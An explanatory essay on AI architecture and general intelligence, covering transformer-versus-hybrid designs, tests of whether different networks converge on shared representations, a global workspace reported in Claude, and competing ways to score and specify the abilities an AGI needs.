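The leading hybrids still contain attention, which is better evidence for the first explanation. In the Kimi team's tests, a model with 15 recurrent layers for each attention layer predicted text worse than a model with full attention. Merrill and colleagues give a good reason for this, which is that a fixed-size state can't recall everything in a long text. Some way of looking up exact details from the past may be close to essential for a general agent. If so, whatever replaces the transformer will keep part of it.

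In 2020 Sara Hooker, then at Google, called the second explanation the "hardware lottery", in which an idea can win because it suits the available machines. Graphics chips are fast when doing many calculations at once. An LSTM can't process the 10,000th token of a text until it has processed the 9,999 before it, while a transformer can process them all together during training. LSTMs might therefore have lost even if they had learned more from each token.

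Hardware has also shaped the transformer's rivals. The recurrent layers in today's hybrids use simplified updates that chips can calculate in large blocks. Zhang and colleagues restricted the updates in their layer further, which made it about twice as fast as the more general version. A recurrent layer that can't be calculated this way is hard to train at scale, whatever its other merits. The large comparisons therefore cover only designs that suit graphics chips, and can't show whether any other design is better.

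Software adds to the advantage. Sun writes that tools for the newer layers were much less mature than those for full attention, and that many of these layers leave chips idle waiting for data. In theory, the newer layers start to need less computation than full attention at a few thousand tokens. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) reports that they become faster in practice at about 8,000. The gain in speed also depends on how many requests the model serves at once. With texts of a million tokens, Kimi Linear produced each token about six times as fast as full attention when it served many requests together, but only about twice as fast when it served one.

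Some of these obstacles are disappearing. One problem on Sun's list was reusing stored work when many requests begin with the same text. Moonshot wrote software to do this for Kimi K3 and contributed it to a widely used open-source project. Hybrids have spread quickly since 2025, as software for transformers' rivals has improved. This suggests that transformers did not owe their position only to being the best design.

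The number of companies that use similar designs is weaker evidence than it appears, because they read each other's reports and hire each other's staff. The AliceAI team, for instance, adopted Moonshot's recurrent layer and its three-to-one ratio, though it tested the layer first. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the designs of their strongest models. Kimi concedes that K3 trails two of these, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether architecture contributes to the gap.

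The two explanations are compatible, because under bounded optimality the best program depends on the machine that runs it. Transformers may be close to the best design for graphics chips and moderately long texts, but not for other machines. The tests at equal computation suggest that even on those chips a good hybrid is at least slightly better than a transformer, and that several designs differ only modestly in performance.

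A different architecture might work best for a machine with much less energy available. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a human brain through a 90-minute session of its games would cost about 0.6 cents, while Astra's best run cost $18,817. The two figures are not directly comparable, since Astra's run covered the whole test and its price includes much more than electricity. But the gap is so wide that the best design for a data centre may be a poor guide to the best design for a brain.

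## Testing whether different designs converge on the same internal structure

Two systems with very different architectures can still come to organise their knowledge in the same way. If the structure of the world allows only one good way to do this, every successful general agent will end up with it. The differences between a transformer and a hybrid, or between the forebrains of birds and mammals, would then matter much less than they seem to. This is probably the best argument against the view that general intelligence can take many deeply different forms. Researchers can test it on artificial networks because they can record everything that happens inside them.

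### The Platonic representation hypothesis

When a neural network processes a picture or a sentence, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called a representation or embedding. The numbers work like coordinates on a map. In a good vision model, photos of two beagles lie close together and far from a photo of a bus. Each model has its own coordinate system, so researchers compare models by which items lie near each other in each one, rather than by the numbers themselves.

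In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that real objects cast on a wall, and the hypothesis treats images and sentences as the shadows.

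Huh and colleagues expect convergence partly because a representation that works for many tasks has to meet more requirements than one that works for a few, so fewer representations qualify as models become more general. Larger models are also more likely to find the best of these, and networks' tendency to learn simple patterns narrows the range further.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proves that some networks would converge in an idealised world. These networks learn how much more often two things occur together than chance predicts. Suppose rain appears in 20% of scenes, umbrellas in 10% and both in 8%. By chance, they would appear together in 2% of scenes, so they occur together four times as often as expected. The network sets their similarity to the logarithm of 4, plus a constant. In the idealised world, every scene has exactly one photo and one description, so counting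 photos and counting descriptions both give 4, and a vision network and a language network learn the same similarities.

Real photos and descriptions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may never fully describe a solar eclipse.

### Measuring agreement with five items

The usual measure of agreement is the overlap between nearest neighbours. Suppose a vision model places photos of five objects along a line, with an orange at 0, a lemon at 2, a tennis ball at 3, a racket at 9 and a frying pan at 10. A language model places their captions with the orange at 0, the lemon at 1, the frying pan at 4, the tennis ball at 9 and the racket at 10. For each object, we find the two nearest others in each model and count how many the models share. Real models use hundreds of dimensions,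 but the calculation is much the same.

| Object | Nearest two by photo | Nearest two by caption | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | lemon, tennis ball | lemon, frying pan | 1 of 2 |
| Lemon | tennis ball, orange | orange, frying pan | 1 of 2 |
| Tennis ball | lemon, orange | racket, frying pan | 0 of 2 |
| Racket | frying pan, tennis ball | tennis ball, frying pan | 2 of 2 |
| Frying pan | racket, tennis ball | lemon, orange | 0 of 2 |

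The models share four neighbours out of ten, so their score is 0.4. This is below chance. Two models that chose neighbours at random would score 0.5 on average, because each picks two of only four other objects. We therefore need to compare a raw score with chance to interpret it.

### The results in 2024

Some earlier evidence came from joining parts of different networks. In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi connected the first layers of one vision network to the later layers of another, with a simple trained link between them. The combined network could work well even when the two original networks had learned from different sets of images. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

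Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by measuring how much they agreed on the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 photographs, meaning the photographs each model represented most similarly. Models that did well on more of 19 test tasks agreed more with one another. The comparison included two architectures, with 61 convolutional networks and 17 transformers, but most of the convolutional networks were small and had learned from limited or artificial sets of images. The strongest models may therefore have had similar designs and training data as well as similar abilities.

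In the better-known result, which compares vision with language, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions and found that better language models agreed more with vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, which means that, of the ten items each model represented as most similar to a given item, the two models shared 1.6 on average. Chance would give a score of about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

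All the vision and language models in that comparison were transformers, so it tested whether different kinds of data lead to the same representation but not whether different architectures do.

### Corrections and larger tests

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores without any convergence. Measures that compare the whole layout of two representations give a positive score even for random numbers, and the score rises with the number of dimensions. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two with 48 layers give 2,304.

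They correct the score by shuffling the captions so that the captions no longer match their images, recalculating it, and repeating this many times. They count only the part of the real score that is above nearly all the shuffled scores. If the real score is 0.30 and 95% of the shuffled scores are below 0.20, the corrected score is (0.30 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20), or 0.125.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On one common measure of overall layout, the correlation between agreement and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On measures of nearest neighbours, it stayed at about 0.85. Better language models matched vision models more closely on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the items were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the measures differ in what they compare as well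 as in whether they cover small neighbourhoods or the whole layout, so either difference could explain the result.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption that names the same make of car. Both matches are reasonable, but they are different. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that used the same kind of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

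Using ten neighbours becomes a stricter test as the collection grows, so *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of the fall to scale. Koepke and colleagues agree that the test becomes stricter, and they found that the score stayed stable when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. But identical representations would pass the test however strict it was, so vision and language models seem to share broad categories and differ in detail. The comparison with same-input pairs is weaker evidence, because one of those pairs was two sizes of the same language model.

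More detailed captions closed only part of the gap. On a separate set of images, Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words, but agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. They also tested 55 language models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models no longer followed the trend that Huh and colleagues had found, though the trend partly continued on tests closer to plain text prediction. Koepke and colleagues compare the two kinds of model to animals with different senses, such as a bat that perceives its surroundings through echoes.

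### Translating without a dictionary

If two models arrange texts in the same pattern, it should be possible to match the patterns without knowing which points correspond. Someone could match two unlabelled maps of a country's towns, even with one turned on its side, by looking for the same clusters and gaps. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that does this for text models.

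The program learns from a million embeddings from one model and a million from another, all of different texts. Training pushes it towards translations that meet these conditions:

- They are hard to distinguish from the second model's real embeddings.
- Translating them back gives the original.
- Texts that were close together stay close together.

Jha and colleagues then translated embeddings of new texts and looked for the closest match among 8,192 embeddings from the second model. For models built on different base networks, the closest match was the right text between 82% and 100% of the time, compared with 1 in 8,192 for a random guess.

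The results were weaker when conditions differed more from those in training. On medical records, accuracy for such pairs ranged from 1% to 60%. With CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, it ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best run.

The successful translation is better evidence of a detailed shared structure than the neighbour scores, because it would fail if the patterns matched only roughly. But all the models were built on transformers, and Jha and colleagues limit their claim to networks with the same training objective and the same kind of input. Within those limits, models with different training data and different versions of the transformer seem to arrange meanings in much the same way.

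*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports a similar result for people who looked at photographs in a brain scanner. A rotation could match one person's representation to another's without any information about which responses corresponded. This provides little evidence about whether different architectures converge, since all the brains were human.

### What a capable agent must know about its world

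A proof can cover designs that nobody has built. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
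- The agent sees the complete state of the environment and doesn't act at random.
- It can pursue goals that consist of up to n sub-goals in order, including goals that offer a choice between two such sequences.
- Its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, for instance, it does at least 90% as well.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a vending machine's worn button produces a drink 70% of the time, but an experimenter doesn't know this. She tells a robot either to turn left and then get at most 50 drinks from 100 presses, or to turn right and then get more than 50. A capable robot turns right. If she changes the limit to 90, it turns left. By trying every limit, she finds that it switches at around 70, so she can infer that the button works about 70% of the time. She can do the same for other actions and outcomes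 until she has a model of the whole environment.

If P is the true probability of an outcome, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.23 for goals with up to 10 sub-goals, 0.07 for up to 100 and 0.02 for up to 1,000. An agent that can pursue longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues report that their method also recovered accurate models from agents that were much less competent than assumed.

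An agent can meet the theorem's standard while being badly wrong about the relative frequency of rare events. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have a world model at all, since its choices show which action is more likely to work but not how likely it is to work. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that sometimes act at random and see only part of their environment, and to a weaker standard of generality.

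If an agent is competent at sufficiently long-term goals, its behaviour contains the information that an internal model of the world would hold. This counts against the strongest reading of a 1991 proposal by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations because the world is its own best model.

But the theorem holds whatever the agent's architecture, so it isn't evidence for any particular one. It shows that an outsider could extract a world model from the agent's choices. The model doesn't have to be a separate part of the agent, and the agent doesn't have to use it to plan. A lookup table large enough to list the right action for every history and goal would contain a world model in this sense. So would an agent with LeCun's dedicated module, or a language model that works out the rules of a game in its notes.

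### A compass in flies and mammals

The sense of direction provides some of the best evidence that evolution can arrive at the same mechanism in very different brains. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded brain activity in fruit flies walking on a floating ball. A patch of activity moved around a ring-shaped region like a compass needle as the fly turned, and it kept tracking the turns in darkness. In 2017 Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to activate a different part of the ring. The activity moved there, and the original patch faded.

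A simple circuit can keep track of which way a fly is facing. It could have eight groups of neurons in a ring, each representing a direction 45 degrees from the next. Each group excites its neighbours and inhibits those further away, so only one patch of activity survives. Other neurons respond to turning and push the patch one way or the other. If the patch starts at north and the fly turns 90 degrees right, the patch moves two places to east and stays there.

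Mammals have neurons that fire when the head points in a particular direction. Jeffrey Taube, Robert Muller and James Ranck described them in rats in 1990. In 2019, Rishidev Chaudhuri and colleagues found that the combined activity of these neurons in mice moves around a ring of possible states, even during some sleep, although the neurons are not physically arranged in a ring. Theorists had proposed a ring circuit for mammals in the 1990s, long before anyone recorded one in a fly.

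The last common ancestor of flies and mammals lived more than 500 million years ago, so the two compasses probably evolved separately, though some biologists think that parts of insect and vertebrate brains have a common origin. The task explains a good deal of the similarity. A direction of 359 degrees is almost the same as one of 1 degree, so any system that represents direction accurately needs states that form a loop. A system can have such states without neurons wired in a ring. For example, a phone can store the direction as a single number and subtract 360 when it reaches 360. The shared circuit may be a good way to represent direction with neurons, but it is only one component, and the two kinds of brain divide their work very differently.

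### A workspace in a language model

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, concerns a much larger part of the mind. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version for the brain. According to the theory, many specialised processes work in parallel, mostly unconsciously, and a small amount of information at a time enters a workspace that makes it available to all of them. Someone who hears a smoke alarm can describe the sound, remember it, and decide to leave the building, because the information reaches the systems for speech, memory and planning.

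In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, reported a similar structure in the language model Claude. It describes a set of representations, called the J-space, in a band of middle layers. The model can put these representations into words and use them for many purposes. If "France" is active there, for example, the model can go on to name its capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still held a normal conversation but lost more demanding abilities. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space with the brain activity that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning.

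This finding bears more directly on architecture than any of the embedding comparisons, because it concerns how a system divides its work. Nobody designed the J-space, so if the finding holds up, training can produce a large-scale division of work that the engineers' diagram doesn't show. By the rule of scale, that division could count as architecture even though the model learned it.

There are at least two reasons to be careful. First, every layer in a standard transformer reads from and adds to the same list of numbers for each token, so the design already makes information widely available. If Claude's unpublished design is similar, engineers built in part of the resemblance. Second, in the brain version of the theory, information stays in the workspace because signals pass back and forth between distant regions, but a transformer's layers pass information in one direction for each token.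 The two systems might do the same job by different means.

### How the tests can mislead

Models often agree because they learned from the same material. Vision models learn from photos on the web, and language models learn from its text, much of which describes things people could see. Koepke and colleagues expect this overlap alone to produce broad agreement. Language models also learn from many descriptions of what people notice, remember and decide, which may lead them to imitate a human workspace.

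A better test would vary the architecture and the data separately. Suppose two copies of one architecture score 0.60 for agreement when they learn from the same data and 0.30 when they learn from different data, while two different architectures score 0.55 and 0.25 under the same conditions. Changing the data lowers agreement by 0.30, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.05. This result would be good evidence that different designs learn the same things from the same experience, but much weaker evidence that every learner must arrive at the same representation of reality.

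*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a similarity score depends on the data researchers feed into the models as well as on the models themselves. Two models might represent photos of animals and vehicles in similar ways but represent paintings differently.

Researchers looking for a structure can also produce it through their own design choices. Grid cells, neurons that help mammals track their position, fire when the animal is at points that form a regular triangular pattern. In 2018 two teams reported similar patterns in artificial networks that had learned to navigate, and many people took this as evidence of convergence. In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained thousands of such networks. Most learned the task, but few developed the pattern unless the researchers made particular choices that favoured it.

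The workspace finding carries some of the same risk. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says that the theory of Dehaene, Naccache and Changeux inspired much of the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache say that the report changed as they discussed it with the team, partly in response to their questions. Those discussions probably improved the tests. But a team that starts from one theory may not notice a structure that resembles nothing in the brain. An independent team with a rival theory could check for such a structure.

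*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a correlation can't settle what a representation is about. A frog's brain responds to flies but also to small dark pellets that move the same way, so its response could stand for "fly" or for "small dark moving thing". Two models may likewise group the same photos together for different reasons, and a test that uses only photos of flies won't reveal the difference.

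### What convergence would show

Two networks with the same architecture and behaviour can still be organised differently inside because of how they learned. In 2025 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that produced the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The other had the same layers and connections, but the researchers used ordinary training to make it copy the picture. Changing one connection in the first network could open and close the skull's mouth, while changes in the second tended to distort unrelated parts of the picture together.

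In biology, different mechanisms can also produce the same result. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) describes the small tubes in a newt's kidney. Eight to ten cells normally join to form the wall of a tube. If the cells are abnormally large, fewer are needed, and if they are enormous, a single cell bends around to form the tube. The newt's need for a tube of a certain size explains why the tubes look alike, but it doesn't determine how many cells there are or how they make the tube.

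Shared requirements of this kind could explain most of the convergence found so far. Text models need to place similar meanings close together, agents with long-term goals need information about what their actions do, and animals that navigate need to represent direction as a loop. These requirements constrain what a system must know or do, and many architectures can meet them. They still limit diversity, because designers have good reason to expect any general agent to contain certain information.

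To show that architectures themselves converge, researchers would have to start with systems that divide their work differently and find that learning or evolution leads them to the same division. One way to test this is to look for a workspace like the J-space in other designs. If hybrids, diffusion models and agents with separate modules all developed one, even without learning from human text, the case for a single best architecture would be much stronger.

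## Choosing the capabilities an agent needs

Designers need to decide what a job requires before they can choose between two architectures for it. There are at least two ways to do this. They can use a single human template, which requires every general agent to do what a capable person can do, or they can list the abilities that each agent needs for the tasks in its niche. The list is more useful for designing an agent, although the template is better for finding out how close machines have come to people.

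Whether a system counts as generally intelligent can depend on which capabilities the definition requires. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that AI systems already have artificial general intelligence (AGI) because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under only one of five families of definition, the one based on task performance. It failed under definitions that require a particular range of abilities or efficient learning of new skills. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, but the definitions clearly measure different things.

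### Ten human abilities

The best-known classification of human mental abilities is Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, or CHC. It combines Cattell and Horn's distinction between fluid and crystallised ability with John Carroll's 1993 reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test results. CHC has three levels. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a shape, are grouped into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and the general factor, g, is at the top. Psychologists identify the groups by using factor analysis to find tests on which the same people tend to do well.

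Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used CHC to turn a vague idea into a score. They define AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both range and skill. They chose ten broad abilities, made each worth 10% of the total, and scored two OpenAI models:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
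| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | Think of many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
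| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories because it retained essentially nothing from one conversation to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that users can overlook such gaps because other abilities partly make up for them. A programmer can paste an entire project into the model's input every time, and a search engine can supply facts that the model recalls unreliably. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that pasting in the whole project takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context.

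In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so its 57% is a poor guide to current systems, but it shows how the method works.

The template can also miss abilities that nearly everyone has, because it comes from tests of people. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if people differ in it. Almost every adult can recognise a kettle from behind, so a test of this would hardly separate one person from another, but a robot might fail it. Hendrycks and colleagues also left out touch and movement because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or motors.

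### What a total can hide

In a total score such as 57%, ten points for mathematics count the same as ten points for memory. Suppose a woman gets full marks for everything except storing new memories, where she gets zero, much like Henry Molaison after his operation. She would score 90% but couldn't live alone or hold most jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues give the same example for an AI system, which is why they recommend reporting the profile as well as the total. They also accept that other weights could be reasonable.

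A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so high scores elsewhere can't offset a single zero. GPT-5 and the woman with amnesia both score 0. That result shows that an ability is missing but gives no information about the others, so someone with nine perfect abilities scores the same as a system that can do nothing.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities, each out of 100, their generalised mean is

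M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p).

The number p determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, and with p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes weaknesses even more. An agent with only two abilities, scored at 90 and 10, has an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18. Fourati calculates M(p) for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. The GPT-5 result is based on a slightly earlier total of 58%.

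This measure exposes a serious gap. The woman with amnesia would score a little under 40% instead of 90%. But the exact figures depend heavily on choices that have nothing to do with intelligence. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to avoid dividing by zero. Without that replacement, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 0 instead of 16%, and with a number a thousand times smaller it would be 8%. The range of p matters more, since averaging from 0 to 1 would give GPT-5 about 45%.

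Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30 out of 100 for storing memories. Its ordinary total would rise from 57% to 60%, while its coherence score would more than double, to about 54%. Part of that jump is reasonable, since some memory is far more useful than none. But the coherence score would also rise a lot for a system that went from remembering nothing to remembering very little.

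Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles. Fourati points out that these scores are closer to GPT-5's 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for the 24% figure, because GPT-5 did much better on many other tests. The more basic problem is that the measure treats all ten abilities as essential for every agent, so it penalises a system that can't hear even if nobody will ever speak to it.

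### Comparing machines with a sample of people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's framework for scoring an AI system on ten separate faculties, with no overall total. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The system and a large sample of people do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults who have at least finished secondary school. The system's score for each faculty is the percentage of people it outperforms.

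Comparing a system with real people is better than comparing it with an imagined well-educated adult, but it also shows how demanding a human template can be. In one of the profiles Burnell and colleagues describe, a system scores above the human median on all ten faculties. If human abilities follow a bell curve and all correlate with each other at 0.5, only one person in eleven would do so. Burnell and colleagues write that a system that lags behind humans in any of the ten can't match the generality of human intelligence. If lagging means scoring below the median, ten people in eleven would also fall short of this standard.

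The framework describes what a system can do and leaves open how it does it. Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for machines. For example, the division between short-term and long-term memory is a fact about human brains, so they propose testing only how well a system keeps track of information over time. They also doubt that an intelligent system needs every human sense. Machines may have useful abilities that people lack, such as measuring distances with laser pulses.

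They recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, and not just the model. That seems right, given how much changing the harness improved GPT-6 Astra's scores. But it makes some tests harder to interpret. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the result no longer measures its memory, so the people in the sample should have internet access too.

Much of this is still a plan. In Google's announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) identify learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the faculties with the largest gaps in testing, and invite researchers to compete to design better tests. Burnell and colleagues stress that tests of faculties can't replace tests of a system in the job it will do.

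### Starting from the niche

In *From Pursuit of the Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach*, Kurshan (2023) argues that designers should stop looking for a universal architecture and build a range of AGIs for different uses. A robot with a small battery and a customer-service system in a data centre have different goals, sensors and limits, so Kurshan expects them to need different designs. All the AGIs would share only the design process, including the safety requirements.

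Kurshan relies partly on the contrast between human and octopus brains, which has the same weakness as Sloman's use of animals. Kurshan's comparison between the robot and the data centre is better because it starts from requirements and limits. But Kurshan doesn't build or test either system, and the two might share an architecture and differ only in size.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the human template for a different reason. They call the usual human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. If so, passing or failing a single test proves little. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle may still be very capable, as people who fall for optical illusions are. And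 a language model with a high IQ score may lack abilities that people with that score usually have.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that any formula for combining abilities into one number is arbitrary, because an equally plausible formula could give a very different result. This is a strong objection to a score meant for every possible agent, but a much weaker one once somebody has named the job. For example, a hospital buying a robot has good reasons to care more about skill with medicines than skill with poetry.

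Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* and deny that people are general at all. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human chess player ever, who would lose to a program that isn't particularly hard to write. They argue that we call him good at chess only because we compare him with other people, and that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

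Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to this argument in 2025, saying that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence and that a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. These claims can both be true, because the first is about what a brain could learn without those limits and the second is about what it can learn in a lifetime. Neither counts against general intelligence if that means the ability to reach a wide range of goals, not all of them.

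Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no free lunch theorem to argue for specialisation, although the theorem assumes a world without the regularities of ours. A second argument is that an agent with limited energy has less for each task as the number of tasks grows, until each gets almost none. But that follows only if every task needs its own share. Suppose ten tasks each take 100 hours to learn, and 60 of those hours go on the same basic skill, such as reading. Ten specialists need 1,000 hours in total, while one generalist needs 60 + 10 × 40, or 460.

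### Versatility as an ability

The most direct reply to the case for specialisation is that versatility is itself the valuable ability. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares people with peregrine falcons and sperm whales. A falcon would drown in the deep sea and a whale can't fly, but people have flown faster than falcons and dived deeper than whales, although evolution didn't prepare them to do either. The example somewhat overstates what an individual human mind can do, since the aircraft and submarines took many generations of engineers to build, but no number of falcons could have built them.

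The supplement treats generality as a matter of degree and suggests judging it by how much an agent can learn rather than how much it knows. In its example, two women move to a new town. Alice memorises each route she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way to places she has never been.

Whether Beth's method is better depends on how many places she has to go. Suppose Alice takes an hour to memorise each route, while Beth spends ten hours on the map and then five minutes planning each route. Beth's method takes less time in total only if there are at least eleven places to visit, so an agent with only three destinations should memorise each route as Alice does.

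Goldfeder and colleagues are closer to this position than their title suggests. They recommend an adaptable intelligence that could learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and they would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. Such a system would be a very versatile learner, even if it ended up with a separate specialised skill for each task. So if a niche regularly produces unfamiliar problems, the list of abilities it requires should include learning, with a minimum level set as for every other ability.

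### Whether AI scores share a general factor

If one general factor explained nearly all the differences between AI systems, designers could replace a long list of tests with a single one. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for such a factor by treating 39 language models, released between 2019 and 2025, like people taking a set of 14 tests. Only 19 models had scores on all five main tests, and among these, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the 40–60% typical for people.

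Part of this is progress, since newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a figure of 66% in a much larger sample, of 591 models. So AI scores share a strong general factor, at least on written tests of this kind.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is less certain. On four tests, the factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four models released from September 2024. Krakauer suggests that reasoning models have begun to specialise but acknowledges that the last group is too small to confirm it. With only four models, even four unrelated tests would on average produce a leading factor that accounts for more than half of the variation. When Krakauer instead pooled the models, adding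 them one at a time, the factor consistently accounted for more than 90% of the variation on the same four tests.

As with g in people, a strong factor needn't come from a single mechanism. It could also arise because the models learned from much of the same text and their developers aimed at many of the same tests. The factor also can't predict abilities that nobody tested. Krakauer's five main tests cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, so a model that does well on all of them might still forget what its owner told it the day before.

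### Working out the requirements for two agents

A niche becomes a usable target in four steps:

1. List the agent's tasks, including rare ones where failure would be serious.
2. Work out which abilities each task needs, and set a minimum level for each.
3. State the limits on time, energy, money and communication.
4. Choose tests that resemble the job, and decide in advance which results count as failure.

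The table does this for a robot that looks after an elderly woman at home and for a cloud-based system that does mathematical research. The numbers are invented, but a real team would have to choose similar ones.

| | Home-care robot | Mathematics researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Bring meals and medicines, help her stand, notice falls, call for help | Find proofs and counterexamples, and explain them |
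| Vision | Identify 99% of household objects in poor light | None, if problems arrive as text |
| Hearing | Understand 98% of requests with the television on, and ask about the rest | None |
| Touch and movement | Support her arm without bruising it | None |
| Mathematics | Count doses and tell the time | Solve a suitable research problem in at least 2% of attempts |
| Memory | Remember a change of medicine for a year | Remember failed approaches until the project ends |
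| Learning | Use a new appliance after three demonstrations | Use a definition published last week |
| Speed | React to a stumble within 0.2 seconds | Finish within a week |
| Power for computing | 50 watts | 50 kilowatts |
| Connection | Work safely for a day without one | Always available |

The robot's power limit comes from its battery. If the battery holds 1 kilowatt-hour and has to last eight hours, the robot can use 125 watts on average. If its motors and sensors use 75 watts, 50 watts are left for computing.

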